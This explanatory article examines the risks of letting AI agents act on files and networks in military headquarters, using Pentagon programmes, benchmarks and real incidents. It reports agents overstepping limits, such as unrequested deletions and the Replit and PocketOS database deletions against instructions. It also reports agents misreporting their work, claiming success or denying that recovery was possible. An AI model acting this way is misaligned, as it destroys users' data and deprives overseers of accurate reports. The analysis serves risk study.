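# AI agents in military work: the risks of letting language models act on files, software and networks

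## From writing text to acting on a computer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot's user reads that text and decides what to do with it. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take steps towards a goal and use the result of each step to choose the next. If someone asks how to free up space on a disk, a chatbot will list suggestions, but an agent may delete files without checking with the user first.

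Armed forces already use language models to summarise intelligence and draft documents, and some are beginning to let them act as agents. In a Foreign Policy article, *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote that agents can "take actions on computers to create, organize, and delete files", and can also manage the steps of a workflow, build software, use the internet and deal with other agents. He expects armed forces to adopt them over the next few years for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. In his view, the dangers of military AI go well beyond autonomous weapons.

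### The loop and its parts

Bolin, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. A user types a request. An orchestrating program, which engineers often call the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note about the computer it is running on. The program sends this combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to do something, such as list the contents of a folder. The model has no direct access to the disk, so the program carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

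The model's only information about the folder is therefore what the prompt contains. If a tool returns an outdated list, the model works from it. The prompt also has a maximum length, and when a long task approaches that length, Codex replaces the accumulated record with a shorter one and continues. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that such compression can drop safety limits that a user set at the start, because nothing in the task involves them until the agent breaks them.

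*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of an agentic AI system for a headquarters. The table applies that list to a small staff task in which an officer wants to tidy a shared folder and send the current plan to three units.

| Part | What it does | In the folder task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | Carries requests in and results out; lets a person watch and override | The window where the officer types |
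| Orchestrator | Runs the loop, splits up the task, hands out pieces | The program that keeps calling the model |
| Model | Interprets the request and picks the next action | The language model |
| Memory and data | Holds the working text, notes from earlier sessions, and document stores | A note from last week about which plan is current |
| Tools | Perform the actions that the model may request | List, read, move, delete, send |
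| Environment | Everything the tools reach | The shared drive, the mail server, the three units |
| Subagents | Take on a piece of the task | A second agent that only compares versions |

An agent's memory can persist from one user to the next, so an officer who comes on watch in the morning may be using an agent that still stores what the night shift told it.

### The same task with and without an agent

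Suppose the folder holds forty files, and four of them have "plan" in the name. With a chatbot, the officer copies the file list into the chat and asks what to do. The model suggests keeping the plan with the latest date and deleting the other three, and it drafts a covering message. The officer has to delete the files and send the message herself. She opens the suggested file before attaching it and finds last month's plan, which has the latest date because a colleague opened it and saved it again yesterday. The wrong suggestion has wasted a minute of her time.

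The officer still handles every deletion and every addressee herself, so she has a chance to notice a mistake. If she is in a hurry, though, she may delete whatever is listed on the screen.

Now she gives the same request to an agent. The first tool call lists the folder and the second fetches the dates. Three more calls delete the "old" plans, including the current one. Another call looks up the addresses of the three units, and the next sends them last month's plan. The first thing the officer reads is the model's final message, which contains no tool call and states that the folder is tidy and the units have the plan.

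Both times, the model mistook the date of the last save for the date of the plan. In the chatbot this produced only an incorrect sentence, but when the model ran as an agent it left a file missing and three units misinformed.

### What changes when the model can act

The biggest change is that a person may review an agent's action only after it has taken effect, if at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, from agentic AI, which can plan and take actions without requiring a person to intervene. A program can make the agent wait for a person's approval before certain calls, but somebody has to build that step and choose which calls need it.

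*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a recorded run with odd results. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. All the damage came from two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, which were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

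Both also show that an agent's actions can be hard to undo. An engineer could restore the agent to its state before the mistake, but the account would still have the wrong name and the colleague would still have the message. Wang and colleagues compare this to older problems with transactions spread over several computers, where restoring one machine does not reverse effects that have already reached the others. In the folder task, a backup may recover the deleted plan, but it cannot unsend the message. The officer can send a correction, but she must hope that each unit reads it before acting on the first version.

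Nobody has published a count of how often military agents take actions that cannot be reversed, and the best available figure is civilian. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A typical example was an email to a customer. The figure deserves some caution because Claude itself rated the calls, and it rated each one without seeing the steps before and after. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. A military headquarters sends more messages and writes less code, so its share of irreversible calls could well be higher.

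The agent's privileges, meaning its rights to read, change or run things on a computer system, now matter as much as the quality of its answers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. If the agent in the example can only read one folder, the mix-up over dates leads to a wrong recommendation. If it can also delete, a file is lost. If it runs under the officer's account and that account opens the whole drive, the same mistake can reach the files of every other section in the building. The guide's example of excessive privileges is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Technical limits may also cover less than a user expects. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, the isolated space that limits what a program can reach, applies only to the agent's own command tool, and that tools from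 other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

The guide also recommends that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, co-wrote the guide. Read strictly, the advice would rule out nearly all uses of agents on a secret network.

### Small errors over many steps

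Each tool result goes back into the prompt, so each step builds on the results of earlier ones. If the agent mistakes last month's plan for the current one, it will compare other files against the wrong plan, summarise it and send it, even if it does each of those later steps correctly. A file may even contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs, which mostly involved answering research questions, so the percentages may not carry over to staff work. They do suggest that someone who checks only the end of a task will be looking far from where the error began.

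If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, and no step affects another, the probability that it completes n steps without an error is p^n. The folder task could easily take fifty steps, since the agent may open each of the forty files before it moves or sends anything. At 99% per step, the probability of completing fifty steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the agent would make at least one error in about two runs out of five.

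The result is very sensitive to p. The chance of completing fifty steps without an error is about 8% at 95% accuracy per step, and about 95% at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the success rate drops to a given level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded up. For a success rate of one half, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, which helps people who build agents and is also a reason why people will give agents longer tasks.

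The formula p^n assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents violate all three assumptions, which is why *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The formula also treats all errors alike, so filing a leave roster in the wrong subfolder counts the same as sending three units the wrong plan. An officer deciding whether to use the agent therefore also needs to know which steps can do harm.

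### The networks where this would happen

A headquarters uses more than one network. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) keeps separate networks for information at different levels of secrecy. Its *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data, and a further service for top secret data. A separate "cross domain" policy covers connections between networks of different classification, because moving a file from a higher network to a lower one may leak classified information.

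Cloud services have their own scale, the impact level (IL), which grades them by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the scheme, began with six levels and later dropped the first and third, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* recounts. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* gives the remaining four:

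- IL2: public or non-critical information
- IL4: controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but has restrictions on who may see it
- IL5: more sensitive unclassified information and national security systems
- IL6: classified information up to secret

People also use the term IL7 for anything above IL6. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term "semi-official", and DISA's *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History* records that the agency once deleted its section on data above secret to avoid confusion. Even so, the agreements that the Pentagon announced with eight AI companies in May 2026 cover both IL6 and IL7.

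Before a system can run on such a network, an official has to grant it an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the remaining risk. For cloud services, Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* describes a path that starts with choosing an impact level, continues with a review by DISA and ends with sign-off by the "mission owner", the defence organisation that will use the service. An official can therefore grant an ATO to a system with known flaws, and is accountable for that decision. Richard and colleagues observe that whoever decides to field a system weighs test results against operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation.

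An impact level describes how sensitive the data in a service may be. It does not measure whether an agent will pick the right plan, so an agent approved for an IL6 network can still delete the wrong file there.

Security engineers usually sort harm to a computer system by whether it affects confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (records are accurate and nobody has altered them without authority) or availability (people can get at the system when they need it). Armed forces need all three at once, often in a hurry. Richard and colleagues judge command and control partly by whether the picture of the operation is accurate and complete and whether decisions come in time. If the agent deletes the only current plan an hour before a unit moves, availability has failed, even if a technician restores the file by the afternoon. If it attaches an annex that one of the three units has no clearance to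 see, confidentiality is lost and cannot be restored. These needs can also conflict, since an agent that stops whenever it is unsure protects the files but may leave the units without a plan.

One flaw can cause several kinds of failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a small fault in the orchestrator, which coordinates the agents, makes them replan repeatedly until the system slows down. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. During the disruption, one agent also picks up a bad tool that gives access to sensitive data.

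Wrong records are perhaps the easiest of these harms to underrate, because nothing visibly breaks. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays a New York Times report that investigators in the military's continuing inquiry had attributed the strike to human error, because coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the neighbouring base. No agent was reported to be involved, but an out-of-date entry in a file was enough to cause the strike, and keeping files up to date is the sort of chore that people would like to give to an agent.

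It is unclear whether language models are good at acting on a computer. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long simulated editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest had corrupted about a quarter of the content, on average, by the end, and giving the models tools did not help. The errors were few but severe and silent, so a staff officer skimming a tidy folder would have little reason to look for them. Newer models may do better.

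## Where armed forces use AI agents and what the agents can touch

Most of the agents that US military staff have built so far read documents and draft text. Such an agent could have picked the wrong plan from the officer's folder, but it probably could not have sent that plan to anyone. A few others fill in forms or speed up reporting. A newer programme connects agents to intelligence and operational systems, where a mistake could do far more damage.

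### Agents that read and draft

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. All its tools are approved for Impact Level 5 (IL5), so they are allowed to handle sensitive unclassified data. The Department of War offers every employee free training on the platform, but there is no public count of how many have taken it.

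The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). Harper (2026) put the number of "power users", the platform's heaviest users, at about half a million. Some of this growth follows from orders, such as the Navy's instruction in January that its organisations move to GenAI.mil by 30 April (Military Times, 2026). Navy guidance also forbids putting personal or health information into the platform, which is one of the few published limits on what staff may enter into these models.

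In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets people build agents by describing the job in ordinary language instead of writing code. Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives examples such as drafting notes before a meeting, writing up an employee for an award, or breaking a project into a checklist. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds writing memos based on images and building apps that analyse financial data. Users can share an agent with their team, so one person's badly written instructions may affect many people's work.

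In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, a Pentagon official says the most popular agents draft "staff estimates", which set out what an operation would require, and reports on lessons learned. A person should review each draft before submitting it.

It is less clear whether these agents can change anything outside their own workspace. One user, writing in DefenseScoop, called the agent creator largely a customisable chatbot builder. The user's agent could write a brief on personnel recovery every morning but could not email it to anyone, even the user. This is only one account, and Google may have added more tools since. Still, nearly all the examples Google and the Pentagon chose for the launch are documents. An agent of this kind resembles the chatbot in the folder example, with saved instructions and a schedule added.

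Even an agent that only reads files can create a security risk. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical system that can read maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans. If someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer is a list of the force's weak points. No single document contained that list, and it may be more sensitive than any of its sources.

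The amount of data that agents can reach is also growing. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Pentagon's data office now works with 800 data sources, and its principal deputy chief, Andrew Mapes, described GenAI.mil as a way to bring models to data that people could not easily use before.

### How many agents there are

The most detailed count dates from mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after Agent Designer became available. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense reported 103,000 agents and more than 1.1 million sessions, with use then averaging about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one person using one agent once. Agents had therefore run about eleven times each on average, but a popular one can run thousands of times a week, so many must have run only once or twice. The average since the launch was higher, at more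 than 220,000 sessions a week, so use may have dropped once people had tried the tool.

Later counts are hard to reconcile with this one. On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* credited staff with "deploying hundreds of thousands of agents". In July the figure was again more than 100,000, according to *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Edwards, 2026). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, claims over 40,000 agents in the first week and more than half a million since.

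If people built 40,000 agents in the first week, they built about 63,000 in the next four, or roughly 16,000 a week. At that pace the total would have been about 135,000 on 1 May, nearly 300,000 in early July and half a million around October. Google's figure is plausible for this autumn, and the July figure looks like an old minimum that someone repeated. The May figure doesn't fit this pace. Perhaps the department counted every copy of a shared agent, or the press office rounded up by a lot.

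The session counts also conflict. In late May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported an official total of more than 870,000 sessions, which is lower than the April total. A running total cannot fall, so one office must have used an older number or a narrower definition.

It seems that staff had built about 100,000 agents by mid-April and have built many more since. None of these counts shows how many agents are still in use or what data each one can open. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but admitted that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

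### Forms and business systems

On 31 August the Pentagon added two more products to GenAI.mil, both at IL5. The Department of War describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work, with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions). Starshield AI's Grok for Government has reusable "playbooks" that store a unit's way of doing a job, and the department suggests it for market research and managing supplies.

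These additions bring agents closer to the Pentagon's business systems. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*) that staff can use ChatGPT Mil for repeatable jobs such as filling out travel forms. Public descriptions of these products rarely make clear whether the model can submit the form itself or must leave that to a clerk, who could catch a wrong date.

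Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the platform. Vincent reports that the company wanted contract terms to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the government in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

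More form-filling agents are likely. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents that change how the department's offices work.

### Classified networks and operational data

The eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for IL6 and IL7 networks are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War says their products will "augment warfighter decision-making", which could mean anything from a search tool to an agent with access to live operations. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter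 to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that Congress and the public had learned little about the tools' use.

An agreement to deploy a model also doesn't mean that an agent is already in use. Edwards reports that in July Stanley still described moving GenAI.mil's models to higher classification levels as a plan.

Agent Network is the clearest example of a programme that connects agents to operational data. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026, in partnership with the US military's Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The project builds on technology from Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already does much of the Pentagon's targeting analysis, and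 from Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if that is true, the agents still choose which findings to turn into options. A commander can reject a bad option but cannot pick one that the agents left out. If a database still lists a school as part of a military base, as in Minab, an agent that relies on it may pass the mistake on in a neat list. A commander who gets the list within seconds may also feel some pressure to decide just as fast.

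Other descriptions of the project are broader. The Department of War's January memo described its range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles, which is a looser duty than making every decision. The Pentagon has not said whether the agents can write to the systems they scan or only read them. Much of the announcement is in the future tense, including a promise of rigorous testing, so it is better evidence of intent than of agents already at work in a headquarters.

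People disagree about whether language models can do this kind of work. Defense One cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the word fragment in which it reads and writes, so it will give a wrong answer if a task needs more operations than the available tokens allow. The argument is persuasive for a model working alone, but an agent can pass a hard calculation to an ordinary program. Such a program helps much less when the problem is an old report that looks like a new one. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also warned of a confident agent that keeps no log and has no person accountable for its decisions.

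Outside the United States, NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, a data platform, in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. In 2024, researchers in China, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an experimental military chatbot they had built on a freely available model from Meta. Neither case is evidence that agents are taking actions on a military network.

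### Claimed time savings

Captain Ryan Hetrick leads the task force that helps units adopt GenAI.mil, and his team embeds with soldiers to build tools for their jobs. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) lists the 82nd Airborne Division among the units the team has worked with. At a conference in November 2026, Hetrick said that an agent his team had built in a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

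That would be a saving of 85%, but MeriTalk's account of the talk doesn't include how the time was measured. The hours could be working time or elapsed time. Hetrick's team may have timed the job once or many times, and the 15 hours may or may not include checking the agent's output. His other example was an agent for the government's World Cup task force that reduced the time for a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That saving is easier to believe because the task is short and people repeat it often.

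The Pentagon's broader claims are even vaguer. The May announcement described staff "cutting many tasks from months to days" but named none of the tasks. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, said a short-handed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result the team's best in five years. He conceded that there might be no "cold, hard metrics" for such gains and compared them to the switch from typewriters to word processors. He has a point, since few people measured the gains from that switch either. But language models can make up text, which typewriters can't, and none of these claims includes an error rate.

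Officials also have a reason to want high usage figures. The Department of War's January memo orders the data office to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and it makes future funding depend mainly on those measurements. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so an office that wants to keep its funding has an incentive to build agents and log sessions.

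### The case for speed

The January memo calls military AI a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and concludes that "speed wins". Commercial models improve every few months, so a force that takes years to approve one will fight with an obsolete tool. Units also learn what a model is good for by using it, so an opponent who starts sooner will learn sooner. On this view, caution has a downside that safety reviews tend to leave out. Breaking Defense reports that Mapes told a symposium the military can no longer take five to ten years to bring in something new. According to Graham, when others called for a slowdown in AI development this September, the Pentagon's AI chief answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

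The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The memo lists authorities to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

This argument is reasonable for agents that write drafts, because a poor draft takes only a few minutes to fix and the person who corrects it learns something about the tool. The argument is much weaker for agents connected to operational systems, where the first mistake may be a message that nobody can recall or a strike on the wrong building. The memo makes a single comparison of the two risks for everything from office work to the kill chain, and estimates neither. Some commands are more careful in practice. Army Cyber Command still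 keeps a person in the loop for all its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

The memo also calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which affects agents that already work well. A unit could spend weeks learning where its agent goes wrong, and the next month the agent could have the same name and instructions but run on a different model.

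## Creating, moving and deleting files

When an agent can create, move and delete files, a vague request can lead to a lost document. If the user leaves out a detail, the agent may guess and pick the wrong folder or too many files. The computer carries out the command because the account has permission. The agent then reports that the job is done, and the user may not check.

### From a vague request to a missing file

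*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the officer's folder, in which a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like an old settings file but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted all five when it ran on the Sonnet 4.6 model. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

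The user in this case never said which files mattered, and people rarely do. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of scenarios with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. With another model, the gap was 17 percentage points in these hand-picked scenarios but less than 3 in a more varied set. Stating clear limits in the request seems to help, but how much is unclear.

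Sometimes the agent gets the path (the address of the file or folder) wrong. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete a temporary directory and ends the sentence with a tilde (~) to sound friendly. On many systems a tilde also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deletes that instead. The team tested six models on 3,757 requests containing such symbols, and the models misread 38.6% of them on average. More than 90% of the misreadings produced valid commands, so no error message would have warned the user. The researchers chose symbols that look like code, so everyday requests should go wrong far less often.

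The computer will not catch a mistaken deletion, because it checks only whether the account may delete the file. The user's last chance to catch the mistake is the agent's report, which may also be wrong. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a test of risky agent behaviour, only three of five files upload, but the agent reports that all five did. In an email clean-up described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota and deleted nothing, but told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread.

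*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of simulated apps. Agents that declare when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In a second group of tests, the rate of false success was 44–52% where only the agent could act and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. A headquarters could therefore catch many false reports with an ordinary program that checks the folder's contents afterwards, though the program would need a list of what the folder should contain.

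### Four kinds of file error

A backup works well against some of these mistakes and hardly at all against others.

| Error | In the folder task | Does a backup repair it? | Will anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent deletes the current plan | Usually, if the copy is recent and stored elsewhere | Yes, when someone needs the file |
| Overwriting | It saves last month's plan under the current plan's name | Only if the backup keeps earlier versions | Perhaps not, since a file with the right name still opens |
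| Misfiling | It moves the plan to another section's folder | It restores the file to its place, but people may already have read the stray copy | The owner may, but will probably assume that someone deleted it |
| False content | It changes a time or a grid reference while tidying the text | Only if someone can tell which version was last correct | Rarely |

Deletion is the easiest of the four to notice and repair, although it sounds the worst. Misfiling is easier to miss. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". The work may have been fine, but it wasn't where the people waiting for it were looking. About 69% of the inaccurate claims in that study overstated what the agent had achieved.

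False content is the hardest damage to repair. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tested how well models preserve documents by asking them to make an edit and then reverse it, which should restore the original. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% for similarity to the original after two edits and 80.9% after twenty, so a short trial would have made it look much safer than it was. Most of the models edited Python code almost without loss, but even the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Military plans are mostly ordinary prose and tables, so results for code probably understate the risk to them.

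Backups can make false content harder to fix. If a system keeps thirty daily copies of a plan and nobody notices a wrong grid reference for a month, every copy will contain the error.

### How often agents damage files

The main benchmark by Qu and colleagues has 500 scenarios. They ran these about 7,500 times across four agent products and six models. All the requests were harmless, and the agent could complete each task without overstepping. The share of runs in which an agent overstepped, for example by deleting a file or reading a password it didn't need, ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%.

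The software around the model mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude Code, because the researchers had switched off its permission prompts. When people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they also found that about a quarter of the ones flagged by the scoring program were false alarms.

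Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested file management more directly. They asked agents to delete a named file, find and delete a file that didn't belong, move a piece of code into a new file, or move it into an existing one, then compared the files before and after. Depending on the agent and model, agents deleted at least one file they hadn't been asked to delete in 3.5% to 24% of runs, and changed unrelated files in up to 21.5%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made unrequested deletions in 12% of runs.

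The agents' most common fault was reading too few files, or the wrong ones, before acting. Some deleted the wrong file because they hadn't checked which files the rest of the program used. With written rules added to the prompt, the share of runs with unrequested deletions fell from 7% to 4.5% in OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5% in smolagents, another agent running the same model.

These rates are alarming for anyone who wants to give an agent unsupervised access to a shared drive, but they don't predict what would happen in a headquarters. Both benchmarks consist of programming tasks that the researchers designed to reveal this kind of mistake, and the models in the second all date from 2025. Newer models may be more careful, although the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands suggests that a better model alone won't solve the problem.

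### Deletions outside the laboratory

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent made by Replit. By the eighth day he was complaining about overwritten code and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

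The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version. He tried anyway and got the data back. The false advice was potentially worse than the deletion, because he might have lost the data for good if he had believed it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating its agent's development databases from those customers rely on. It also improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The freeze had evidently been only an instruction, since the agent could still write to the live database.

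A similar case followed nine months later. On 24 April 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem, which it chose to fix by deleting a storage volume. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions ruled out destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

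The backups on that volume disappeared too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the data, had recovered it by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, that the agent's credential gave access to the customer's whole account, far more than the task needed. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to requests from programs.

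Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's own agent holds destructive actions for a user to review. But in a complaint on the company's forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer says they asked that agent to look into a connection error and it deleted a database and a disk with about 400 MB of backups. This is one person's account, and the thread is marked as solved with no public explanation.

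The software writer Jack Vanlightly mentions another case, in which a Gemini agent deleted a user's files within days of the Replit incident. Most of what is known about these events comes from angry customers and embarrassed vendors, not from independent investigators. The cases are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to notice and post about an empty database than a single figure that an agent changed in a report.

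### What a small error rate adds up to

Armed forces could use far more agents than PocketOS did, so even rare mistakes would add up. In an invented example, 100,000 agents each change ten files a day, for a total of 1,000,000 changes. One change in 100,000 is wrong, and technicians can recover 95% of the affected files.

- Errors per day: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10
- Permanent losses per day: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

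An agent would therefore permanently destroy one file every two days, or about 180 a year, despite getting 99.999% of changes right. Halving the error rate would halve the losses, and so would raising the recoverable share from 95% to 97.5%.

This calculation assumes that somebody notices every mistake while a good copy still exists. If people miss one in five of the recoverable errors, another 1.9 files a day stay wrong (10 × 0.95 × 0.2), for a total of 2.4. Most of the lasting damage would then be to files that technicians could have restored.

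The average also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. An average of ten wrong changes a day could mean ten separate mistakes each day, or one command every few months that wipes a whole drive. A headquarters could probably cope with the separate mistakes, but losing a drive might stop it from working when it is needed most.

### Plans that units act on

A backup cannot call back units that are already acting on the old plan, and another agent may have picked it up too.

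*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested what happens when one agent passes outdated notes to another. The stronger models coped well if they also received a current note that the evidence supported. Without that note, every model relied on the outdated conclusion in between 69% and 97% of cases. In the folder task, the first agent has deleted the current plan, so a second agent would have nothing to compare the old plan with, and using a better model would help little.

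*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) found something similar with models from six providers. Outdated records lowered the models' scores by 32 to 58 percentage points, more than any other kind of faulty record, and contradictory records lowered them least. The researchers warn that their automatic scoring is only a rough measure of correctness. Still, the result makes sense, because an outdated record looks normal, while a contradiction gives the agent a reason to check.

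### Records and logs

Deleting files to tidy a folder may also be illegal. Under the Federal Records Act, US agencies can destroy official records only as allowed by schedules the National Archives has approved, and an agency's head must report any unlawful destruction. A superseded plan is useless to the unit but may still be a record, especially if an operation went wrong and investigators want to know what people believed at the time. An agent that judges files by whether anyone still needs them for work will miss that they may be records.

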